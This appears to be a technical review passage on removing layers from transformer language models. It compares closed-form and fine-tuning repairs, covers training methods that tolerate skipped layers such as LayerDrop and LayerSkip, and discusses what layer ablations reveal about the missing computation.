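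Suppose pruning removes layers $s$ to $s+n-1$. The next surviving layer then receives $h_s$ instead of $h_{s+n}$, and the difference is the sum of the missing writes,

$$\Delta=h_{s+n}-h_s=\sum_{k=s}^{s+n-1}(a_k+m_k).$$

After layers are pruned, the residual stream usually has the wrong size and direction. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues found that every layer increased the average magnitude of the stream's coordinates, and that one early layer increased it by more than 70%. Removing any layer therefore leaves the stream too small for the layers that follow.

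A repair estimates $h_{s+n}$ from what the shortened model still computes. The simplest methods need no gradient descent. They run the intact model on calibration text, record the residual stream before and after the layers to be pruned, and calculate a correction from the recordings.

### Rescaling the stream

Prune&Comp, the method from *PRUNE & COMP*, multiplies the stream at the cut by one number. For a single removed layer $l$, this is

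$$c=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\lVert h_{l+1,i}\rVert_1}{\lVert h_{l,i}\rVert_1}\right],$$

where $\lVert h_{l,i}\rVert_1$ is the total absolute value of coordinate $i$ over the tokens in a calibration batch. The correction adds nothing to the running cost. The stream at the cut is the embedding plus all earlier writes, so multiplying the embedding weights and the output weights of every earlier sublayer by $c$ multiplies the whole sum by $c$. The earlier layers still compute the same things, because normalisation removes the extra scale before each sublayer reads the stream.

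But normalisation also limits what rescaling can repair. The next sublayer $f$ receives the same normalised vector with or without the correction, so $f(ch)=f(h)$ and

$$ch+f(ch)=c\left(h+\tfrac1c f(h)\right).$$

Multiplying the stream by $c$ is the same as dividing later writes by $c$, apart from an overall factor that later normalisation removes. This stops those writes from overwhelming a stream that is now too small, but it does not correct the stream's direction at the cut.

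Restoring the balance can still help a lot. Chen and colleagues used Block Influence to choose 5 layers to remove from Llama 3 8B. With Prune&Comp, the pruned model's average perplexity on three texts fell from 28.7 to 14.6, compared with 8.5 for the intact model, and it retained 93.2% of the intact model's question-answering performance. Part of the gain comes from a better choice of layers, because Prune&Comp rescales after each removal and then rescores the remaining layers.

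### Fitting a linear map

A linear map can change the stream's direction as well as its size. ReplaceMe, a method from 2025, applies one to the last MLP write before the cut. In the notation used earlier, the stream leaving layer $s-1$ is $\hat h_{s-1}+m_{s-1}$. ReplaceMe changes it to $\hat h_{s-1}+m_{s-1}T$, with vectors written as rows, and chooses the matrix $T$ to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{tokens}}\lVert \hat h_{s-1}+m_{s-1}T-h_{s+n}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert T\rVert^2.$$

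The first term is the squared error in the repaired stream, and the second discourages large entries in $T$. Like the scale factor, $T$ can usually be merged into existing weights, so it adds no computation at inference. Gemma 3 is an exception because it normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. But $T$ acts only on one MLP's output, so it can't recover information that the missing layers used from elsewhere in the stream.

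Ghosted Layers, the method that Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, propose, uses the whole stream at the cut to estimate the missing writes:

$$M^*=\arg\min_M\sum_{\text{tokens}}\lVert h_sM-\Delta\rVert^2,\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h_s(I+M^*).$$

The matrix $M$ can't be merged into earlier weights, so the pruned model does one extra matrix multiplication at each cut. The fit used 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. That gives 65,536 tokens for a stream of 4,096 coordinates, or 16 tokens per coefficient in each column of $M$.

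To see how rescaling differs from a linear map, suppose the removed block adds the first coordinate of the stream to the second, and the calibration text contains two tokens. The scale factor is $c=1.5$, because the first coordinate's total size stays at 3 and the second's grows from 3 to 6.

| | Token A | Token B | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream at the cut | $(2,1)$ | $(1,2)$ | 5 |
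| Stream the next layer should receive | $(2,3)$ | $(1,3)$ | 0 |
| After rescaling by 1.5 | $(3,1.5)$ | $(1.5,3)$ | 3.5 |
| After the map $(x,y)\mapsto(x,\,x+y)$ | $(2,3)$ | $(1,3)$ | 0 |

Rescaling reduces the error a little, but token A still points in the wrong direction. The linear map corrects both tokens exactly, but this proves little because some linear map will always fit two independent tokens in two dimensions. If the block had added the absolute value of the first coordinate to the second, the same map would fit A and B just as well. On a new token, $(-1,2)$, the map would then give $(-1,1)$ instead of the correct $(-1,3)$, a larger error than leaving the stream unchanged.

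The next table compares repairs on Llama 3.1 8B after LLM-Streamline, a layer-selection method, removed 7 consecutive layers. Perplexity is averaged over three texts and accuracy over nine benchmarks. LinearPatch is an intermediate repair whose matrix has only one free parameter per coordinate.

| Repair | Perplexity | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 8.5 | 67.8% | 1.00× |
| None | 2,398 | 42.6% | 1.26× |
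| Prune&Comp | 186 | 47.3% | 1.26× |
| LinearPatch | 66.1 | 53.3% | 1.24× |
| ReplaceMe | 35.7 | 59.7% | 1.26× |
| Ghosted Layers | 27.8 | 60.0% | 1.24× |

The more general repairs did better here, although Yun and colleagues wrote their own version of Prune&Comp because they found no public code. ReplaceMe recovered almost as much accuracy as Ghosted Layers, even though Yun and colleagues say that earlier repairs left much of the average error at the cut uncorrected. That average is probably an imperfect guide to performance because it counts errors that have no effect on later layers. Small differences in their perplexity results also deserve caution because a few rows for different pruned models are identical to the last digit.

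Yun and colleagues prove that no linear map has a smaller squared error on the calibration tokens than theirs. This is true of any least-squares solution by definition, and it guarantees nothing about perplexity on other text. In their tests, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 21.4 with the full matrix and 501 with only its diagonal. The second figure exaggerates the weakness of diagonal repairs, because they took the diagonal from the full solution instead of fitting a new one. A version of LinearPatch with a fitted diagonal reached 111.

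### Correcting each layer separately

SHIFT-LLM, which Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-LLM Distribution Shift Correction in Depth-Pruned LLMs*, introduce, adds a constant to the linear map and fits a separate correction for each removed layer:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_l+h_lA_l+b_l.$$

They choose $A_l$ and $b_l$ to predict what the removed layer would have written to the residual stream, using 256 samples of C4 and a penalty on large values. They then keep only the 64 most important directions of $A_l$, so the correction takes less than 0.25% of the original layer's computation. Corrections for neighbouring layers can merge into one, because applying two such formulas in sequence gives another of the same form.

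The largest gain was on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a quarter of its layers removed from the deep end and the final layer kept. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 43.3% to 59.1%, compared with 71.0% for the intact model. Gains elsewhere were usually smaller, at 1 to 7 points for two Qwen models. The correction sometimes lowered accuracy, for example by 4.4 points on Vicuna 7B when layers were chosen for removal by perplexity.

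Bahri and colleagues suggest that the method fails when the missing writes are too complex for a formula that handles each token separately. To support this, they removed random layers from Qwen2 1.5B and found that the correction lowered accuracy from 38.2% to 36.1%. But guessing would score about 36% on these benchmarks, so both models were close to chance and the comparison is weak evidence. Their finding that other calibration texts didn't consistently fix Vicuna is better evidence, because it makes unsuitable text a less likely cause of the failure.

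Predicting the whole output, $h_lW_l+b_l$, did much worse than SHIFT-LLM's formula, although the two can express exactly the same functions, with $W_l=I+A_l$. With Block Influence on Qwen2 1.5B, it scored 37.0%, compared with 46.9% for SHIFT-LLM. The penalty probably explains at least some of this gap, because pulling $W_l$ towards zero erases the stream, while pulling $A_l$ towards zero leaves it as it was. Cutting $W_l$ down to 64 directions would also discard most of the stream.

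### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the most powerful repair because it can change the surviving layers themselves. Researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it,

$$W'=W+BC,$$

where $B$ has few columns and $C$ has few rows.

In the SimDiff experiments, Chen and colleagues removed 12 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers and trained the rest with LoRA on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. About 142 minutes of training raised average accuracy from 38.8% to 50.1%. They report this as 81.1% of the original performance, but the baseline in that table matches their Mistral results. The figure is 79.8% when calculated from Llama's own score.

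Bahri and colleagues compared fine-tuning with their closed-form correction on the same pruned models. The table shows average accuracy with a quarter of the layers removed from the deep end of the network. The LoRA runs used 10,000 samples of C4.

| Model | Intact | Pruned | SHIFT-LLM | LoRA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 59.9% | 43.7% | 45.7% | 47.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 65.5% | 49.3% | 53.8% | 55.5% | 56.3% |
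| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 71.0% | 43.3% | 59.1% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 66.8% | 53.5% | 53.0% | 59.4% | 60.1% |

On Llama, the correction achieved about 94% of LoRA's gain without gradient descent. On Qwen2 it achieved only about half, and on Vicuna it didn't help at all. Combining the correction with LoRA worked best in every case, but still left each model 7 to 11 points below its intact version.

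### How repair changes the best choice of layers

All these selection scores rate layers in a model without repair. To find out whether repair changes which layers are best to remove, Su and colleagues searched exhaustively instead of relying on a score, removing layers in pairs to make this feasible. They tested every set of up to 6 pairs in Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and up to 4 pairs in Qwen3 14B, about 53,000 pruned models in total. They measured each one both without repair and with a ReplaceMe map for every gap.

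Let $c(S)$ be the increase in loss from removing the set of pairs $S$. Two pairs interact by

$$\mu(i,j)=c(\{i,j\})-c(\{i\})-c(\{j\}).$$

Each model had 3 to 5 critical pairs, usually near the start, whose removal alone more than doubled perplexity. Among the rest, $\mu$ was generally positive for pairs close together, so removing both did more harm than expected from their separate effects. The interaction weakened with distance and nearly disappeared beyond about 10 layers.

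Without repair, it is therefore better to spread the removals out. Whenever Su and colleagues removed 4 or more pairs, the best choice was two or three separate runs of layers, and removing the best single block gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. This helps resolve Goel and colleagues' earlier disagreement with Garcia about spacing, because an exhaustive search finds the best layers for every spacing.

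With repair, the best layers to remove formed one contiguous block, or one block plus a shorter run. A single map covers a whole gap, so it can correct the joint effect of removing neighbouring layers. Maps for separate gaps can't correct the gaps' joint effect, because each map is fitted as if the rest of the network were intact. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 for the largest number of layers tested in each model.

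| Model and layers removed | Intact | Best choice without repair | Same layers, repaired | ReplaceMe's own choice, repaired | Best choice with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, 12 of 28 | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 99.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12 of 34 | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 149.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 12 of 32 | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 94.0 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, 8 of 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 21.3 | 19.1 |

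ReplaceMe removes the block whose input and output have the highest cosine similarity. On Gemma, this choice gave a perplexity after repair that was 189% above the best possible, and higher than the perplexity from removing a well-chosen block without repair. On Qwen3 14B, removing the block that gave the best perplexity without repair gave a worse perplexity with repair.

Su and colleagues conclude that a selection method should judge each candidate after repairing it. Their greedy search works like SLEB but fits the maps before each test. Across the four models, it gave perplexity 20% to 66% lower than ReplaceMe did, and 4% to 29% lower than SLEB followed by the same repair.

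They also propose a score that needs no pruned models. Let $\delta_t$ be the error that remains in the stream at token $t$ after repair, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream there. The score is

$$\sum_t (g_t\cdot\delta_t)^2.$$

A large error adds nothing to this score if it is perpendicular to the gradient, so the score measures roughly how much later layers respond to the error. This addresses the main objection to cosine similarity. For blocks of a given length, the score's average rank correlation with the true repaired loss was 0.53 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with −0.21 to 0.36 for cosine similarity.

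Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee that the model keeps a given ability. Su and colleagues removed 8 layers from Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Removing the layers that their search chose for low perplexity cut the model's score from 68.4% to 27.0%. Removing ReplaceMe's block instead gave a higher perplexity (40.4 against 22.6) but kept the score at 66.3%. When Su and colleagues used exam questions to search for layers, the score was 67.6%.

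### What a successful repair says about the missing layers

Removing 7 layers from Llama 3.1 8B raised its perplexity on WikiText-2 from 6.2 to 2,301. Ghosted Layers brought it down to 21.4 by applying one fixed matrix to each token separately. This removed about 79% of the increase in loss, so most of the damage isn't evidence that the 7 layers performed complicated computation that the model couldn't do without.

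A linear map can supply the information that removing the layers took away, which mean ablation and an optimal constant cannot do. A successful repair therefore doesn't show that the layers did nothing, or that unfamiliar input caused the damage. In the two-coordinate example, the block copies the first coordinate into the second. If later layers read only the second, the block is essential, and the linear map repairs the model by making the same copy.

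One way to separate these explanations is to fix $A_l$ at zero in SHIFT-LLM's formula, leaving only the constant $b_l$. The best $b_l$ is then the layer's average write, so the repair becomes mean ablation of the whole layer. If this removes most of the damage, the later layers mainly needed the average write, not information about the current input. If the damage disappears only when $A_l$ is fitted too, the layer was probably supplying information that a linear map can reproduce.

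Su and colleagues made a related comparison when trying to explain why nearby layers interact. The interaction remained when they replaced the removed layers' writes with their averages, so they ruled out a shift in the stream and attributed the interaction to lost computation. Their test shows that the average displacement isn't responsible, but a stream with average writes can still be off-distribution.

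A map that works on one token at a time can't use information from other positions. If it restores a behaviour, the missing attention either wasn't needed for that behaviour or wrote something predictable from the token's own stream. Damage that remains after a linear repair is harder to interpret, because it could come from missing nonlinear computation, missing attention, unsuitable calibration text, or a fit that weights all squared errors equally. The low MMLU score after repair is ambiguous in this way, since Su and colleagues fitted the maps on Wikipedia text. Refitting them on exam questions would test whether the calibration text was the problem or the missing layers did something that a linear map can't.

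## Training models to tolerate skipped layers

The repairs described so far start from a model trained with every layer active. The alternative is to skip layers at random throughout training, so that the remaining layers learn to work when others are missing.

### Stochastic depth and LayerDrop

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, wanted to train very deep image classifiers faster. For each small batch of images, they switched off residual blocks at random:

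$$h_{l+1}=h_l+M_lF_l(h_l),\qquad \Pr(M_l=0)=p_l=\frac{l}{L}\,p_L.$$

"Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth" increased the drop probability $p_l$ linearly from almost 0 at the first block to $p_L=0.5$ at the last, because later blocks build on the simple features that early blocks extract. About 40 of the 54 blocks ran in an average update, which saved roughly a quarter of the training time. At test time every block ran, with its write multiplied by $1-p_l$ to match its average size in training. Error fell from 6.41% to 5.25% on CIFAR-10 but rose slightly on the much larger ImageNet, from 21.78% to 21.98%.

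In training on CIFAR-10, this scheme almost certainly never ran all 54 blocks together. The chance of that happening in a given update is about 1 in 22 million, and training took about 176,000 updates. The full-depth network still beat one that always trained at full depth. A configuration can therefore work well without appearing in training, if training covered enough similar ones.

Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, applied the idea to transformers for a different purpose, to remove layers after training. Their method, LayerDrop, gives every layer the same drop probability, 0.2 in most experiments. When they deleted every other layer of a 16-layer language model, the remaining 8 layers had a validation perplexity of 20.78 with no further training, and fine-tuning improved it only to 20.56. Pruned LayerDrop models also did better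 than small models trained from scratch, whereas models trained without LayerDrop performed poorly when pruned the same way.

With a drop probability of 0.2, only about 0.7% of training passes omit 8 or more of the 16 layers, and about one in 2.3 million omits exactly the 8 that Fan and colleagues deleted. The tolerance extends beyond the combinations that training covers, but not to every combination. Removing consecutive layers did much more harm, especially when they made up the first or last half of the model. For heavy pruning, Fan and colleagues recommend a drop probability of 0.5. According to the 2021 paper *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth*, people choose these probabilities from experience because they have no principled guidelines for setting them.

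### LayerSkip

An early exit stops after the first $E$ layers and passes the stream to the output step, which is the same as skipping all the later layers. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) first checked how much computation this could save in an ordinary model. On one programming prompt, Llama 1 7B needed an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers to reach its final prediction, so even a perfect rule for when to stop would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. They therefore changed the training in two ways.

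The first change is layer dropout that rises with depth. With layers numbered from 0,

$$p_l=p_{\max}\big(2^{\,l/(L-1)}-1\big),$$

where $p_{\max}$ was 0.1 or 0.2. When they trained from scratch, they also raised the probabilities gradually over the course of training. The second change is an early-exit loss, which scores the prediction at every depth through the model's one output step $g$:

$$J=\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} w_l\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(h_{l+1}),Y\big),\qquad \sum_l w_l=1.$$

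Here CE is the usual next-token loss and $Y$ the correct tokens. Later exits get larger weights because prediction is easier there. Applying the loss at every depth on every step slowed training and hurt the final layer, so the training schedule either rotated the loss through the layers or enabled it one layer at a time.

With 32 layers and $p_{\max}=0.1$, dropout omits only about 1.4 layers per pass on average and would practically never omit the last 16 together. The early-exit loss, rather than dropout, therefore makes stopping after layer 16 a normal condition for the model.

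The table compares original models with versions that Elhoushi and colleagues trained further with LayerSkip. In the half-depth rows, the models stop after 16 of their 32 layers. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam from the pruning experiments, and Natural Questions is a test with short factual answers.

| | Llama 2 7B: original | Llama 2 7B: LayerSkip | Llama 3 8B: original | Llama 3 8B: LayerSkip |
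|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia perplexity, full depth | 4.32 | 4.30 | 5.63 | 5.38 |
| Wikipedia perplexity, half depth | 1,900 | 8.12 | 110,000 | 12.2 |
| MMLU, full depth | 46.0% | 43.1% | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| MMLU, half depth | 38.9% | 40.2% | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| Natural Questions, full depth | 25.1% | 23.2% | 30.3% | 27.5% |
| Natural Questions, half depth | 0.06% | 4.07% | 0% | 4.63% |

LayerSkip greatly improves perplexity at half depth, but a half-depth model still can't answer most factual questions. The full-depth model also gets worse in ways that perplexity doesn't show. After LayerSkip training, Llama 3 8B predicts Wikipedia slightly better than before, but its MMLU score falls by 6 points and its GSM8K score falls from 54.2% to 45.0%. Some of these changes could come from the extra training text rather than from LayerSkip, since the comparison is with the original model, not with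 one trained on the same text without LayerSkip.

The original models' half-depth perplexities make their middle layers seem to contribute less than they do, because the output step was never trained on streams from that depth. Belrose and colleagues trained an affine map for each layer, called a tuned lens, that converts the layer's stream into the form the output step was trained to use. This substantially lowered the perplexity of intermediate predictions without changing the model, so the intermediate streams already contained some of the information needed for prediction.

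### Drafting and checking

Since early exits make mistakes, Elhoushi and colleagues use them only for drafts. Their self-speculative decoding works in rounds:

1. Run the first $E$ layers repeatedly to draft $d$ tokens, one after another.
2. Run the remaining layers on all the drafts at once, which gives the full model's choice at each position.
3. Keep the drafts up to the first disagreement, add the full model's token there, and start the next round.

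The second step is fast because a transformer can check several known tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones one at a time. This step also reuses the early layers' results from the first step, so no layer runs twice on the same draft.

When summarizing news, Llama 2 7B drafted 12 tokens per round with 8 of its 32 layers. The full model accepted 68.9% of these tokens, and generation ran 1.86 times as fast. ROUGE-2, which measures word-pair overlap with a reference summary, was 0.078, compared with 0.079 for the original model and 0.012 for early exit alone. Speedups ranged from 1.34 to 2.16 times across models and tasks.

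Checking guarantees only that the output is as good as the full-depth model's. On TOPv2, a test of turning commands into structured form, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ran twice as fast, but its share of exactly correct answers fell from 85.9% to 82.9%. Checking couldn't recover the difference because LayerSkip training had lowered the full-depth model's accuracy.

LayerSkip's speedup isn't always larger than an unmodified model can achieve. Draft & Verify, a 2023 method, drafts tokens by skipping a model's middle layers, without retraining it. With Llama 2 13B, LayerSkip achieved a larger speedup than Draft & Verify on one summarisation task (1.81 times against 1.56) and a smaller one on another (1.34 against 1.48).

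The speedup depends heavily on how many draft tokens the full model accepts. Suppose a round drafts 12 tokens with 8 of 32 layers, then checks them with the other 24. If checking 12 tokens takes as long as generating one, the round takes the time of $12\times\tfrac{8}{32}+\tfrac{24}{32}=3.75$ full passes, so it must produce at least four tokens to save time. *Pipeline Parallelism is All You Need for Optimized Early-Exit Based Self-Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports that the full model rejects most draft tokens at each step, which adds overhead and delay.

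Newer models may also be harder to adapt. When Elhoushi and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on increasing amounts of text, its half-depth perplexity rose sharply as its full-depth perplexity fell, unless they used the early-exit loss. This could explain why Llama 3 was so much worse than Llama 2 at half depth, and why it lost more at full depth after LayerSkip training. The title of *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) suggests the same concern. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest using their method from the start of pretraining, but they trained their from-scratch models on only 26 billion tokens, too few to show how much performance a modern model would lose.

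### Tokens that leave no keys and values

Some methods choose which layers to run separately for each token, so that easy tokens use less computation. This can leave gaps in attention. At each layer, a token uses the keys of earlier positions to find information and their values to retrieve it, and the layer computes both from the residual stream. If an earlier token skipped the layer, it has no key or value there, so later tokens that run the layer can't attend to it.

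LayerSkip avoids missing keys and values because its checking step runs the remaining layers on every draft token it keeps. Other early-exit methods recompute the missing keys and values, keep a separate cache for each depth, or copy state from another depth. *vSkipper* (2026), a system for serving models to many users, computes every layer's keys and values for every token, even when the token skips the rest of the layer. A layer's keys and values depend only on the residual stream entering it, so they are unchanged at the first layer a token skips. They can differ at later layers because the stream lacks the skipped layer's output.

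The bookkeeping is also harder when tokens run at different depths. The set of active tokens changes from layer to layer, and *vSkipper* recomputes its record of where each token's cache is stored whenever the set changes. If the record were outdated, one user's request could read another's cache without raising an error.

Leaving out the keys and values of tokens that skip a layer saves memory, but it can make the model's predictions worse. With a quarter of the computation removed, *Informed Routing in LLMs* (2025) prevented tokens that ran a layer from attending to those that skipped it, which raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 8.93 to 11.21. *Probe and Skip* (2026) stores keys and values only for active tokens, but it allows skipping only in chosen layers and only while the model reads the prompt. A token that skips one layer can also rejoin at a later one.

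LayerSkip's dropout omits a layer for a whole training sequence at once, so it doesn't prepare a model for attention between tokens that have passed through different numbers of layers.

### Is a trained-in skip on-distribution?

The best comparison comes from *SkipPipe* (Blagoev, Chen and Ersoy, 2025), which skipped parts of a model during training to reduce the time that machines spend waiting for one another. It divided a 500-million-parameter Llama-style model into stages, each a fixed run of neighbouring layers. Every batch skipped some stages but never the first. The table gives perplexity on scientific papers when the trained models skipped random stages. An asterisk marks cases where the skip also had to cut a stage in half.

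| Skipped at inference | Trained at full depth | Trained with 25% skipped | Trained with 33% skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.59 | 8.32 | 8.96 |
| 25% | 29.58 | 8.50 | 9.80* |
| 33% | 33.35 | 10.57* | 9.00 |
| 50% | 81 | 9.90 | 9.57 |

Skipping half of a model trained in the ordinary way multiplied its perplexity by more than nine. For a model trained with a third of it skipped, skipping half raised perplexity by only 7%. That left its perplexity 11% higher than the ordinary model's at full depth.

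In the cells with asterisks, the model in the last column did worse with a quarter of its layers skipped than with half, and the middle model did worse with a third skipped than with half. Missing computation can't explain this, because both models did worse with more of their layers running. The asterisked skips cut a stage in half, whereas training had always kept or skipped each stage whole. Blagoev and colleagues infer that layers within a stage learn to depend on one another. The differences are small and come from one model, but they suggest that training teaches a model to tolerate the particular kinds of gap it has seen, rather than missing layers in general.

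### What skipping such a model reveals

Training a model to tolerate skipped layers changes how it divides computation among them, so skipping a layer in that model can reveal little about an ordinary model, even when the skip is on-distribution. Suppose two layers should together write the number 1 to the stream, and training minimises the squared error. Under ordinary training, any split that sums to 1 is optimal, including one where layer 1 writes 1 and layer 2 writes nothing. If training instead drops each layer half the time, independently, the only optimal solution is for each layer to write 2/3.

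| Training | Both layers run | Skip layer 1 | Skip layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one possible result | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each layer dropped half the time | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Skipping layers in the second model correctly shows that its layers are interchangeable, but the same conclusion would be wrong for the first model, where layer 1 does everything. These changes are intentional. Fan and colleagues drop groups of weights to make them redundant, and Elhoushi and colleagues want the model to rely less on its later layers. A researcher who gets cleaner ablations by training with layer dropout is therefore measuring a different model from the one that training without it would produce.

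GPT-2 tolerated deleted layers better than Pythia did, and Lad and colleagues conjecture that dropout was responsible. This is plausible, and the SkipPipe results show that training conditions alone can greatly affect robustness. But GPT-2's dropout zeroed individual activations, not whole layers, so the model was never trained with a layer missing. Self-repair also occurred in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, and residual image classifiers tolerated deleted layers without being trained with stochastic depth.

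The conjecture concerns the difference in robustness between GPT-2 and Pythia, not whether robustness exists, so these findings don't refute it. A direct test would train two otherwise identical transformers, one with ordinary dropout and one without, and delete the same layers from both. This would help show how far results on GPT-2 generalise, because dropout has become less common in pretraining. Elhoushi and colleagues note that the GPT-3 and Llama papers don't mention dropout, and that PaLM's pretraining didn't use it.

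### Retraining after removal

Another way to avoid unfamiliar input is to remove something first and then train a new model without it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), for input features such as pixels rather than for layers. It evaluates methods that estimate which pixels matter to an image classifier:

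1. Rank the pixels of every image by their estimated importance.
2. Remove the top-ranked share from all the images.
3. Train new classifiers on the altered images, five times for each setting, and measure their accuracy.

If accuracy falls, the removed pixels held information that the new classifiers couldn't get from the remaining pixels. Accuracy may stay the same because the removed pixels were uninformative or because other pixels carried the same information. When features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until every copy has been removed.

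Retraining removes one distortion but introduces others. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new classifier can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the blurriness of an importance map biases its score. More fundamentally, *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the test measures a series of new models, so it indicates which features matter in the dataset, not which ones the original model used.

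That limit applies even more strongly to layers. In the two-layer example, removing layer 1 from the ordinary model destroys its output, but retraining would let layer 2 learn to write 1 and fully restore the output. The recovery shows that layer 2 can learn a function that layer 1 performed entirely in the original model. Fine-tuning a pruned model is ambiguous in the same way, and more training makes the ambiguity worse because the remaining layers have more opportunity to learn something new.
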